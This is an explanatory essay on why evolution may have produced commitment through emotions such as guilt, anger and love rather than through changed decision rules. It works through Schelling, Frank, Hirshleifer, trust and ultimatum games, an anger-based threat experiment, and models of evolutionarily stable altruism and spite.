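# Why evolution produced commitment through emotions and preferences rather than better reasoning

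## The commitment problem and two ways to solve it

A commitment problem arises when an agent would gain if others believed its promise or threat, but will have no reason to follow through when the time comes. A borrower who wants a loan from a stranger faces this problem, and so does a shopkeeper who wants thieves to think he will pursue them no matter what. People often behave as though they had solved it, repaying strangers they will never meet again and taking revenge even when it leaves them worse off. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, by the economist Robert Frank (1987), describes situations in which people must bind themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. Frank and another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, proposed that emotions such as guilt and anger bind people to these acts. On this view, natural selection changed what people want. It could in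 principle have changed how they reason instead, and it is not obvious why it didn't.

David Hume described the problem long before the theory existed. In his example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help, but the farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gives another example in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding after the release. Schelling's best suggestion is that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or commit such an act in front of his captor.

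### A trust game

A simple two-person game with made-up payoffs illustrates the problem. The truster moves first. If she keeps her money, each player gets 1. If she hands it over, the trustee can either honour the trust, which gives each of them 2, or abuse it, which gives him 3 and her 0.

Game theorists predict what the players will do by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working back to the first. At the last move, the trustee can get 3 by cheating or 2 by cooperating, so he cheats. The truster can foresee this, so she knows she will end with 0 if she trusts him and 1 if she doesn't, and she keeps her money. Both end with 1, although they could have had 2 each. The temptation to cheat leaves the trustee worse off, because he never gets the 3 and would have had 2 without the temptation.

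This trustee is step-by-step rational, meaning that at each moment he picks the act that is best from then on, whatever he planned or promised before. Giving his word does not help him, because it does not change the payoffs of 3 and 2. Even an intention that the truster could see would not obviously help, since it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention if there is a benefit in ignoring it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

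Sometimes outside circumstances make keeping a promise the better choice. Schelling points out that corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a firm without it. Splitting a deal into instalments also works. Two parties who have each agreed to give a million dollars to charity if the other does can pay in small amounts, so that neither ever risks more than one payment. The hard case is a single encounter with no court and no audience. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, argue that commitment can sustain cooperation even there, between unrelated players.

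### Gaining by giving up freedom

The insight that an agent can profit from losing freedom of action is Schelling's. His essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and its central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". (Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled in 1993 that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, "not the book itself".)

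In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will not go above $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, because at $17,000 the buyer would still come out $3,000 ahead. So the buyer makes a public and enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by having made one of his own options worse. Schelling also notes that the seller can get around this by paying the third party to call off the bet.

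Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, call a bet of this kind objective commitment, because anyone who backs out faces an external penalty. In what they call subjective commitment, the penalty is internal, mainly painful emotion. An internal penalty has one advantage over the house buyer's bet: there is no third party to buy off.

### Changing the preferences or changing the rule

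Suppose the trustee feels guilt when he cheats, and the guilt is as bad for him as losing 1.5. Cheating is now worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to him, while honouring the trust is still worth 2. He is still step-by-step rational, but he now prefers to honour the trust. Any guilt that is worse for him than losing 1 has this effect. A truster who knows about the guilt runs the backward induction again, finds that trusting brings her 2, and hands over the money.

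The other remedy leaves his wants alone. This trustee feels nothing about cheating and values 3 above 2. What differs is his decision rule, the procedure by which an agent gets from its preferences and beliefs to an act. Before the game he compares whole plans. If he plans to cheat, a truster who can see the plan keeps her money and he gets 1. If he plans to honour, she trusts him and he gets 2. Honouring is the better plan, and his rule is to carry out whichever plan was best to adopt. When the money is in his hands he sees perfectly well that 3 is more than 2, and he honours the trust anyway. (Philosophers and decision theorists defend relatives of this rule under the names resolute choice and updateless policy.)

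| Trustee | Worth of cheating and honouring, to him | How he chooses | What he does with the money | Payoffs to truster and trustee, if she can tell his type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guilt, step by step | 3 and 2 | best act now | cheats | 1 and 1 |
| Guilt of 1.5, step by step | 1.5 and 2 | best act now | honours | 2 and 2 |
| No guilt, best plan | 3 and 2 | best plan beforehand | honours | 2 and 2 |

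An onlooker could not tell the last two rows apart, and some formal models do not distinguish them either. *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality* (Rtischev, 2012) represents each responder by a "decision logic", a function from the first player's move to the responder's reply. An "act-rational" responder always chooses the reply with the highest payoff at that point, while a "rule-rational" one follows the function it would have done best to commit to. A guilty trustee and a planning trustee have the same function, so the model treats them as the same type.

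Theorists disagree about which of the two solutions Frank himself proposes. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that his account commits him to a change of decision rule, namely constrained maximisation. This is the philosopher David Gauthier's name for a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, even when cheating would benefit the agent more. Fessler and Quintelier object instead that describing an emotion as a commitment device splits a person into a strategic agent and a feeling one, whose pains and pleasures then influence the strategic one. An evolutionary account can avoid this split by treating guilt as part of what a single agent wants. Guilt then becomes common only if those who have it leave more offspring.

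Both remedies fail if the truster cannot tell what kind of trustee she faces. Suppose a share *p* of trustees feel guilt, the rest do not, and all look alike. Trusting earns her 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*p*, so she trusts only if *p* is above one half. Trustees who feel guilt then earn 2, while those who do not earn 3. Below one half, nobody trusts and everyone earns 1, so feeling guilt never leaves a trustee better off. The planner's plan cannot influence the truster if she cannot see it, so his best plan is to cheat. A truster who understands how he chooses his plans will expect this and will not trust him.

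The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2014), in *Fairness and commitment*, illustrates the point with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will destroy all human life if anyone attacks the country or tampers with the device. The tampering trigger keeps the builders from backing out later. The machine would have deterred an attack, but the Soviets had not yet told anyone about it.

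### Threats and the ultimatum game

The doomsday machine is a threat, and threats have the same structure as promises. Schelling remarks that a person who threatens mutual harm has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to bind himself, because if the threat succeeds, he gets what he wants without having to act on it. One way to be convincing is to pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to oneself, though Schelling adds that this is probably easiest for "the truly revengeful".

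The standard model is the ultimatum game. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's version, a proposer suggests how to divide 4 euros, in whole euros, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, she accepts any positive offer, because even 1 euro is better than nothing. The proposer therefore keeps 3 euros, or even all 4, since a responder offered zero gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses.

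If the responder resents a low offer so much that accepting 1 euro feels worse than leaving with nothing, a proposer who knows this does best to offer 2. A rule of refusing anything under 2 has the same result, and for any such threshold, some pattern of resentment produces the same refusals. The most profitable threshold is higher than 2. If the proposer knows that the responder will refuse anything under 3, the proposer will offer 3, because keeping 1 euro is better than getting nothing. Rtischev's rule-rational responder does this and takes nearly the whole sum. Skyrms observes that a responder who can commit in advance and make the commitment known becomes the one who issues the ultimatum.

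Commitment in the trust game makes both players better off. In the ultimatum game it only moves money from one player to the other, and if the responder actually refuses an offer, both end up with less. Trusters also seek out a trustee known to feel guilt, while proposers would rather avoid a responder known for her temper.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below (row player first) are again illustrative.

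| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who defects gets 6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason step by step therefore both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. If the players move in turn, as Hume's farmers do, a commitment by the second to repay cooperation is enough to make it safe for the first to cooperate. When the moves are simultaneous, Schelling notes, both must be able to bind themselves. A commitment to cooperate with everybody would earn 0 against each defector. The useful commitment is to cooperate only with others who share it, so each player has to judge whether the other does.

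### What selection counts

An evolutionary explanation has to distinguish fitness from subjective preferences. Selection favours traits that raise fitness, or material payoff, such as offspring or the resources that lead to them. Subjective preferences are what the agent tries to achieve. The 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the trust game are fitness, while guilt appears only in the trustee's preferences. If a guilty trustee did cheat, he would still get 3 units of fitness, however bad he felt. Each time guilt leads him to honour a trust, he gets 1 unit less than he would by cheating. Guilt can therefore raise his fitness only by changing what the truster does when she knows about it.

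To last, guilt must also be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, no rare mutant can displace it. The threat here is a mimic, an agent that shows the signs of a disposition it does not have. Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that a mutant who only seems committed could have an advantage. Suppose every trustee in the trust game feels guilt and earns 2, and a guiltless mutant appears whom trusters recognise with probability *q*. He earns 1 when they recognise him and 3 when they don't, which averages 3 − 2*q*. Guilt is stable against him if this average is less than 2, which requires trusters to recognise him more than half the time.

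The calculation assumes that first movers can check whether a responder is committed without losing any fitness. Rtischev drops that assumption and finds that a population in which everyone is committed, shows it and checks for it cannot last if showing and checking reduce fitness even slightly. When all responders are reliable, a first mover who trusts them without checking gets the same results and avoids the loss. Commitment can persist, but only in part of the population, and that part grows and shrinks in cycles.

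None of this favours guilt over the planning rule, since selection depends on payoffs and both give the same payoffs. Yet people look more like agents whose preferences have changed. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that laboratory subjects who refuse a low offer know they are giving up money, and do so to get even with the proposer. Responders also tend to be content with an even split, whereas a responder following the best visible plan would hold out for 3 euros in 4 (although that plan would fail against a proposer who could also commit). The planning rule even looks simpler, because one change in how an agent chooses would cover both promises and threats, while preferences need guilt for promises and anger for threats, each at a suitable strength. Why, then, does selection seem to have acted on preferences?

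## Frank and Hirshleifer: emotions that make threats and promises believable

Frank (1988) argues in *Passions within Reason* that self-interested calculation, however good, cannot solve a commitment problem, but a tendency to feel angry or guilty can if other people know about it. In his example, Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it, Jones can press charges, get the briefcase back and send Smith to jail for 60 days, but the day in court will cost him $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he gains nothing by making an example of Smith. If Jones cares only about money, he will let the matter drop, and if Smith knows this, he can steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith knows that Jones would give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see justice done, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to go to court.

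### Which emotion solves which problem

Anger protects Jones by making his threat believable. Guilt makes promises believable. Someone who feels bad about cheating may stay honest even when he is certain nobody would find out, and people who know this about him will want him as a business partner. A blush may give away a lie, as Frank notes in his 1987 paper, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage where trust matters.

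Envy, which Frank links closely to the sense of fairness, helps in bargaining. Somebody who hates getting less than the other side can credibly threaten to reject a deal that would leave him slightly richer, so the other side has to offer him more.

Love makes a promise to stay with a partner believable, and people had to make that promise long before marriage laws could enforce it. In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) retells Frank's argument by comparing couples to landlords and tenants. A landlord and a tenant each settle for the best they have found so far, and each would lose money if the other left as soon as something better came along, so they sign a lease that is expensive to break. Similarly, a partner who chose on the merits would have reason to leave when someone better came along. A person in love is a safer choice because he did not decide to feel that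 way and cannot decide to stop.

In *Can Emotionality and Rationality be Reconciled?* (1993), the sociologist Lynn Smith-Lovin objects that economists bring in emotions only to solve commitment problems, while sociologists see them as a basic feature of social life. Frank's examples certainly don't cover every emotion. Fear and disgust, for instance, have obvious uses that involve no promise or threat.

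### Why the feeling has to be real

A selfish person could work out that a reputation for honesty would benefit him, but once he held his partner's money, he would recalculate and decide to keep it. Feelings don't depend on that calculation. Frank compares them to hunger. Low blood sugar makes people hungry, and hunger makes them eat, whether or not they have thought about nutrition. A dieter can resist eating, but he stays hungry. Similarly, a person who lets a wrong go unpunished stays resentful. Frank likens these feelings to a tax on certain kinds of behaviour, because they make cheating or backing down less attractive without ruling it out.

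Scholars dispute whether emotions in Frank's theory change an agent's preferences or his decision rule, but Frank himself describes a change in preferences. The tax comparison supports this reading, because a tax changes what each option is worth while the taxpayer chooses in the same way as before. Frank also treats tastes and emotions as interchangeable for purposes of analysis, so a person who wants to avoid guilt simply has a taste for honesty. Ross and Dumouchel may still be right about what his account implies.

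People also don't need a strategy in mind to feel these emotions. Pinker stresses that people feel sympathy and gratitude because these emotions helped their ancestors, not because they hope to gain by them. The ancestors may have been just as sincere.

Frank separates honesty from prudence. A customer who tips well at his favourite restaurant is buying good service for next time, and he needs no conscience to do it. He gets no such return from tipping in a distant city where he will never eat again. Frank's reason for tipping there anyway is that character needs practice. Skipping the tip would weaken the feelings that keep a person honest elsewhere, and others could notice the change in him even if they never heard about the tip. Frank takes the same view of paying his taxes, though he admits he does not know whether the benefit exceeds what he could safely have kept. His argument is more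 plausible as an account of how an honest person stays honest than as advice to a selfish person, because someone who tips only to keep up an honest appearance is still calculating and will stop when he no longer expects to gain from it.

Frank thinks some of these emotions are innate, but his argument works equally well if people learn them, as long as those who have them generally look different from those who don't.

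### Cooperators and defectors

Frank regards this last condition, that others can recognise the feelings, as his own contribution. He credits Schelling, Hirshleifer and several others with the idea that an irrational disposition can be advantageous, but none of them had dealt with how other people would notice it.

Frank supports the condition with a thought experiment. He asks people to imagine that they have lost an envelope with $1,000 and their name on it, and whether they know anyone, other than a relative or spouse, who would be sure to return it. Those who say yes are relying on a belief about how bad that person would feel about keeping the money. They cannot be relying on experience, because if the person had kept such an envelope in the past, they would never have found out. Frank concedes that the belief may be mistaken, and that the exercise shows only that people already accept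 his premise. He adds that rough judgements are good enough, just as a forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain is useful to someone planning a day outdoors.

Frank's evolutionary model has two types of people: cooperators, who never cheat a partner, and defectors, who always do. This example uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The share of cooperators in the population is *h*.

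If nobody can tell the types apart, everyone meets partners at random. A cooperator then earns 4*h* on average, and a defector earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*. Defectors always earn 2 more, so cooperators die out. If everyone can tell the types apart without effort, cooperators deal only with one another and earn 4. Defectors are left with each other and earn 2, so they die out.

Real people are somewhere in between. Suppose a cooperator can check what a partner is like, but checking lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1. A cooperator who checks always ends up with another cooperator and earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who doesn't check earns 4*h*, as before. So checking is worthwhile only when 4*h* is less than 3, which means fewer than three quarters of the population are cooperators.

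| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who doesn't check | Cooperator who checks | Best for cooperators | Defector then earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3 | check | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3 | check | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3 | don't check | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 | don't check | 5.6 |

Below 0.75, cooperators check and earn 3 against the defectors' 2, so their share grows. Above 0.75 they stop checking, defectors earn far more than they do, and their share shrinks. The population therefore settles at *h* = 0.75. Neither type can disappear, because cheating pays best when honest people are so common that nobody is on guard, and honesty pays best when cheats are common enough to make people careful. (Rtischev's finding that commitment survives only in part of the population has the same cause.)

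With a scrutiny cost of *c*, the population is in balance when cooperators make up a share of 1 − *c*/4. The harder it is to judge character, the more defectors there are, as Frank also points out in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*. Once scrutiny costs 2 or more, a cooperator who checks earns no more than a defector, and cooperators have no advantage whatever their share of the population.

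The model explains how honesty persists better than how it began. It fixes the cost of scrutiny at 1 no matter how rare cooperators are, but the first honest person in a population of cheats would have had no honest partner to find. Critics have attacked the model mainly for leaving out defectors who look exactly like cooperators.

Ross and Dumouchel raise a different objection, that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each player wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Guilt produces these preferences. If cheating a cooperative partner feels as bad as losing 3, it is worth 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 from cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating still brings 0 and defecting 2. Players who feel guilt are therefore in an assurance game according to their own preferences, but still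 in a prisoner's dilemma in material payoffs. Selection acts on material payoffs, so Frank's model survives the objection. The objection does show why guilt alone is not enough and cooperators have to recognise one another.

### Feelings as a remedy for impatience

Frank's second argument holds even if people can't read each other's feelings. Honesty often benefits even a selfish person in the long run, because a cheat eventually gets a bad reputation. But the gain from cheating comes before the damage, and people tend to give too much weight to immediate rewards.

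Suppose cheating brings 100 today and costs 200 in lost business next year, and a person gives next year's loss only 40 percent of its real weight. The loss then counts for only 80, so he cheats and ends up 100 worse off. Guilt that feels as bad as losing 30 would stop him, because he would feel it at the moment of temptation and it would cut the value of cheating to 70, less than the 80 he assigns to the loss. Anger can help in the same way. Punishing a cheat is a nuisance today and the benefit of not seeming easy to cheat comes later, but an angry person punishes without delay.

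According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank argues that selection did not simply make people more patient because evolution builds on what is already there and does not find the perfect solution. Collins illustrates this with a story that he admits may not be true. Before societies became complex, cheats may have suffered no long-term harm, and impatience was the right policy. Later a reputation for fairness became valuable, but impatience was still useful in other parts of life, so selection added feelings that restrained it where it did harm. Collins also thinks that Frank underestimates the role of calculation. People adjust their honesty to the chance of being caught, and those with higher IQs are more trustworthy, though probably not more emotional.

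Collins's objection has more force against this argument than against the one about commitment. Guilt that corrects impatience makes up for a flaw in reasoning. A perfectly patient person would not need it to protect his reputation, because he would foresee the loss and give it full weight. But in the trust game the trustee has no later loss to foresee, so patience does not stop him from cheating, and guilt that secures trust would be useful even to a flawless reasoner.

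The argument from impatience may still fill a gap in Frank's model, which doesn't explain how guilt first spread. If guilt helped people look after their own reputations, it could have spread before others had learned to recognise it. Once it was common, learning to recognise it would have been worth the effort.

### Hirshleifer's affections and passions

Hirshleifer independently reached a similar theory in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, which circulated as a working paper in 1984 and appeared in print in 1987. *The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer 1993) distinguishes an affection, which is a steady attitude of benevolence or malevolence towards a particular person, from a passion, such as anger or gratitude, which is a response to something the other person has done. Either can induce a selfish person to cooperate, but only under certain conditions.

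One of the conditions concerns who moves last, and it came out of a debate with the economist Gary Becker. Becker's "rotten kid" theorem (1974) holds that a selfish child will act in the whole family's interest if a parent cares about him and shares money with him. For example, suppose the parent always tops up the child's income to a third of the family total.

| Child's behaviour | Child earns | Parent earns | Family total | Child ends with | Parent ends with |
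| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 20 | 100 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Considerate | 10 | 170 | 180 | 60 | 120 |

The child earns less by being considerate but ends up with more, because the parent's gift grows with the family's total income. He does not need to care about the parent. The parent's affection guarantees the gift, since a selfish parent could promise the same gift but would have no reason to hand it over afterwards.

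Hirshleifer replied in 1977 that this works only if the parent has the last word. If the parent hands over 50 at the start, the child can be considerate and end with 60, or selfish and end with 70. He is therefore selfish, and the parent is left with 50. Hirshleifer's example of this mistake is King Lear, who gives away his kingdom and then counts on his daughters' kindness.

Benevolence must also pay in a material sense if it is to survive in competition with selfishness. Hirshleifer insists that it is not enough for the emotional party to feel better. In the example, a selfish parent who gave nothing would face a selfish child and keep 100, so the caring parent does better with 120. But suppose considerate behaviour raised the family total only to 141. The child would still choose it, because a third of 141 is 47 and a third of 120 is 40. The parent would keep 94, less than the selfish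 parent's 100, and selection would work against caring parents even though their children behaved well. (The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari built the same requirement into their models of how preferences evolve.)

Steady malevolence can support a threat in much the same way. A responder in the ultimatum game might feel every euro the proposer gets as a loss of half a euro to herself. If she accepts 1 euro out of 4, the proposer keeps 3, and the deal is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to her, so she would rather refuse and get nothing. An even split is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so she accepts it. But she would be a terrible trustee, because she would enjoy the truster's loss as well as the money. A benevolent person would be a better trustee but would accept almost any offer. Because affections like these do not change with the other person's behaviour, a person needs gratitude and anger to be generous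 in return for a kindness and fierce in return for an insult.

People with these passions still need protection against people without them. Hirshleifer tests a type called Silver Rule, which behaves similarly to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Silver Rule loses to selfish rational players unless it has a good enough chance of detecting them.

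Suppose people play a prisoner's dilemma in turns. Most of them cooperate when they move first and, out of gratitude, copy the first player's move when they move second, so they earn 4 with one another. A selfish newcomer cooperates too when he moves first, because he knows they will reciprocate, and he also earns 4. When he moves second he cheats, earning 6 if the other player trusted him and 2 if the other player recognised him and defected. If they recognise him with probability *q* and he moves first half the time, he averages 5 − 2*q*. He can therefore exploit their gratitude without feeling any himself, and he does worse than they do only if *q* is above one half.

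### Passion as a doomsday machine

Pinker asks whether passion is a doomsday machine like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. People in a rage may ignore their own interests and any appeals, which makes their threats hard to dismiss. Pinker writes that "the intellect is designed to relinquish control to the passions", which can then make its threats and promises believable. Schelling's house buyer needed an enforceable bet to hold his price at $16,000. Pinker's car buyer announces his limit in public and gets his price because everyone knows he could not bear the shame of going back on it.

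Emotions that make threats believable sometimes lead people to carry those threats out. Frank's book opens with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia whose feud lasted more than 35 years, although either could have stopped it at any time by not avenging the latest attack. Pinker observes that honour and vengeance matter most where the law does not reach, such as among herders, street gangs and crime families. We would expect this if their function is deterrence. Anger may also have prevented many attacks, which we cannot count, so a feud does not refute the theory.

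Unlike the Soviet machine, which removes all choice, Frank's tax only makes backing down less attractive, so an angry person should give in if revenge would lose them enough. The experiment in *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) supports Frank here. The first player could share $20 on terms that favoured the second player or grab the larger part. After a grab, the second player could accept what was left or punish, which left both with nothing. When punishing meant giving up $1, and the players could not send messages, 65 percent of second players punished. When it meant giving up $5, only 8 percent did.

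### A theory of threats based on anger

Dufwenberg and colleagues designed the experiment to test a formal theory of how words can make a threat credible without changing the payoffs. The theory builds on Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith's (2019) model of anger, which starts from the psychological finding that angry people have an urge to retaliate.

In one version of the game, sharing gives $7 to the first player and $13 to the second. If the first player grabs instead, the second can either accept $3, leaving her with $17, or punish her. In the model, his frustration is the amount he expected to get minus the most he can still get, or zero if that is negative. He values an outcome at his own money minus *θ* × frustration × the other player's money, where *θ* (theta) measures how prone he is to anger.

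If he expected her to share, he expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170*θ*, and punishing is worth 0. He punishes if *θ* is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he has lost nothing he was counting on, so his frustration is zero and he takes the $3, however irritable he is by nature.

Two patterns of play are therefore stable. In one, he expects her to share and would punish a grab, so she shares. In the other, he expects a grab and puts up with it. A threat can move the players from the second pattern to the first. If she believes the threat and he knows that she does, he expects her to share, and a grab would then make him angry enough to carry out the threat. A player with *θ* = 0 could send the same message but would take the $3 after a grab.

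The experiment had 294 participants, who played 20 rounds against changing partners. First players shared 58 percent of the time when second players could send messages, compared with 41 percent when they could not. In the two-stage game described above, first players shared 66 percent of the time after a threat and 46 percent after other messages. Second players who had made a threat punished 43 percent of grabs, compared with 18 percent for those who had sent other messages.

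That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the second players chose whether to threaten, and those who did may have been the ones who would have punished anyway. Across all games, second players punished 30 percent of grabs whether or not messages were possible. Dufwenberg and colleagues reply that this figure is skewed because only second players who faced a grab had a chance to punish, and that plans to punish, which they recorded in every game, rose when messages were possible. The evidence that threats changed what the first players expected is stronger, because the experimenters asked first players for their beliefs before and after each message. Even after making a threat, second players left 57 percent of grabs unpunished, so they were far from retaliating automatically, as a doomsday machine would.

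The theory takes proneness to anger as given, without explaining its origin. It adds to Frank and Hirshleifer by explaining how a general capacity for anger can become attached to a particular threat. Selection would not have had to produce a separate resentment for every kind of wrong, because what angers people can depend on what they have come to expect.

### What calculation cannot do

Frank thinks a selfish person can reason well and still fail to deter a thief. A Jones who cares only about money can see that he would be safer as the sort of man who goes to court, but seeing this doesn't make him that man. Once the briefcase is stolen, he would have to spend $300 in order to recover $200, and he will always prefer not to. If he were staying in town, calculation might be enough, since punishing one thief would discourage the next. Calculation fails when his later gains don't depend on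 what he does now and the people he deals with know it.

The claim also depends on what "rational" means. Frank uses it to mean "self-interested", and says that this choice makes no important difference. He acknowledges that many writers call people rational if they pursue any goal efficiently. By that standard the angry Jones is rational, and so are the Hatfields if revenge is all they want. In Frank's examples, step-by-step rationality is self-defeating in someone who wants only material gain. The angry Jones avoids this problem because he wants something besides money. A Jones who wanted only money but followed the planning rule would also keep his briefcase, if Smith could tell that he followed it.

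## Models of when altered preferences survive selection

Guilt and anger can benefit the people who feel them, but examples of this don't show that selection would preserve such feelings in general. Since the early 1990s economists have built mathematical models to find out when it would, using the indirect evolutionary approach that Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Güth and Yaari found that a taste for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable in a simple game whose two players knew each other's preferences. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt later obtained a similar result for trustworthiness, again provided that others could see it (Alger and Weibull, 2018, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*).

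### From preferences to offspring

In standard evolutionary game theory, each individual always plays the same strategy. Alger (2022) points out in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that people face many kinds of situation and would have to inherit a separate strategy for each. In the indirect approach, they instead inherit preferences and use them to decide what to do.

The modeller begins with a set of possible preferences, called types. People meet in pairs and play a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither player could better satisfy his own preferences by changing only his own choice. These choices determine material payoffs, and types with higher material payoffs become more common. Behaviour in these models settles long before the mix of types changes.

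The modeller tests whether a type is stable by adding a few mutants to a population of that type, the residents. Almost everyone's partner is then a resident, so the mutants fail if they earn less against residents than residents earn against each other.

Every type in these models chooses rationally at each step given its preferences, so selection can change what people want but not how they choose. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* shows that dropping the assumption of equilibrium play can undo some of the results. The models differ mainly in whether players can see each other's types.

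### A game of joint effort

The economists Helmut Bester and Werner Güth analysed a game in which two partners each decide how much effort to make. Each partner's material payoff is

own effort × (*m* + *k* × partner's effort − own effort).

Here *m* is the basic return on effort, and *k* measures how the partner's effort affects the value of one's own. Each player's effort is worth more when the other works harder if *k* is positive, as in a team, and less if *k* is negative, as when two people fish in the same lake. Each player tries to maximise his own payoff plus *α* times his partner's, where *α* is zero for a selfish player, positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful player.

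Suppose *m* is 1 and *k* is 0.5. A selfish player does best by choosing an effort equal to half of (1 + 0.5 × his partner's effort). An altruist with an *α* of 1/3 also counts a third of what his effort adds to his partner's payoff, so he chooses half of (1 + 0.667 × his partner's effort). Solving these equations for each pair of players gives the following results.

| First player and second player | Efforts | Material payoffs |
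| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish, selfish | 0.667 and 0.667 | 0.444 and 0.444 |
| Altruist, altruist | 0.750 and 0.750 | 0.469 and 0.469 |
| Selfish, altruist, who knows the other is selfish | 0.682 and 0.727 | 0.465 and 0.446 |
| Selfish, altruist, who takes the other for an altruist | 0.688 and 0.750 | 0.473 and 0.445 |

In a population of altruists, everyone earns 0.469. A selfish mutant whom they recognise earns 0.465 and dies out, while one whom they don't recognise earns 0.473 and spreads. The altruists make less effort with the mutant they recognise because their effort is worth less when a partner works less, not because they want to punish him.

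Visible altruism can also get started in a selfish population. The first altruist earns 0.446 while the others earn 0.444, because even a selfish partner works a little harder with someone he knows will work hard. In Frank's model the first cooperator has no such advantage, because he needs other cooperators to interact with.

The stable value of *α* in this game is *k*/(2 − *k*), which is 1/3 when *k* is 0.5. Altruists with this *α* add a third of a unit of effort for each extra unit they expect from a partner. A player who could visibly commit to an effort in advance would take this response into account and choose 0.75. A selfish player who reasons step by step ignores it, because when he chooses he can no longer change what his partner expects. A player who cares a third as much about his partner as about himself has exactly enough extra incentive to make up for this, so he chooses 0.75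 without committing in advance.

A visible mutant can earn at most 0.469 against these altruists, whatever its preferences, because 0.75 is the most profitable effort for an opponent whose effort they can foresee. More altruism would be better for everyone but would not last. Two players who cared about each other as much as about themselves would earn 0.5 each, the most that both can earn. But a visible player with an *α* of 1/3 would earn 0.52 among them, so that type would spread.

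### Stable spite

Bester and Güth considered only values of *α* between 0 and 1, which rules out spite. Other economists removed this restriction. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov found that spite is stable in a wide range of cases. The stable *α* has the same sign as *k*, so rivals become spiteful.

In Alger's example, two people fish in a lake, with *k* at −0.5 and *m* at 10. Two selfish fishers each make an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful mutant with an *α* of −0.5 makes an effort of 4.52, because he likes leaving less for the other. A selfish fisher who knows this cuts back to 3.87, since fewer fish are left to catch. The mutant earns 16.02 and the selfish fisher only 14.98, so spite spreads.

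The stable *α* in this lake is −0.2. Once selection has spread it to everyone, each fisher makes an effort of 4.17 and earns 15.6, less than the 16 each earned when they were all selfish. The spiteful fisher resembles an ultimatum game responder known for her temper, because each gains only by making the other side give way.

### How general the effect is

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) extended these results to almost every game and almost every way of distorting a player's preferences. They proved that in each case some degree of the distortion benefits the player, provided others can see it. The population therefore never settles on pure payoff maximisation, as long as types with higher payoffs grow at the expense of the others.

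Their proof separates the direct effect of a small distortion in a player's preferences, which is that he departs slightly from the act that is best for him, from the indirect effect, which is that others respond to his new preferences. A selfish player starts at the top of his payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a small departure barely lowers his payoff. The effect of others' responses need not be so small.

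In the game of joint effort, a visible altruist with an *α* of 0.1 among selfish players loses about 0.0003 by working too hard and gains about 0.0015 from his partner's extra effort. With an *α* of only 0.01, his gain is about a tenth as large and his loss about a hundredth as large, so some small amount of altruism is always worth having in this game.

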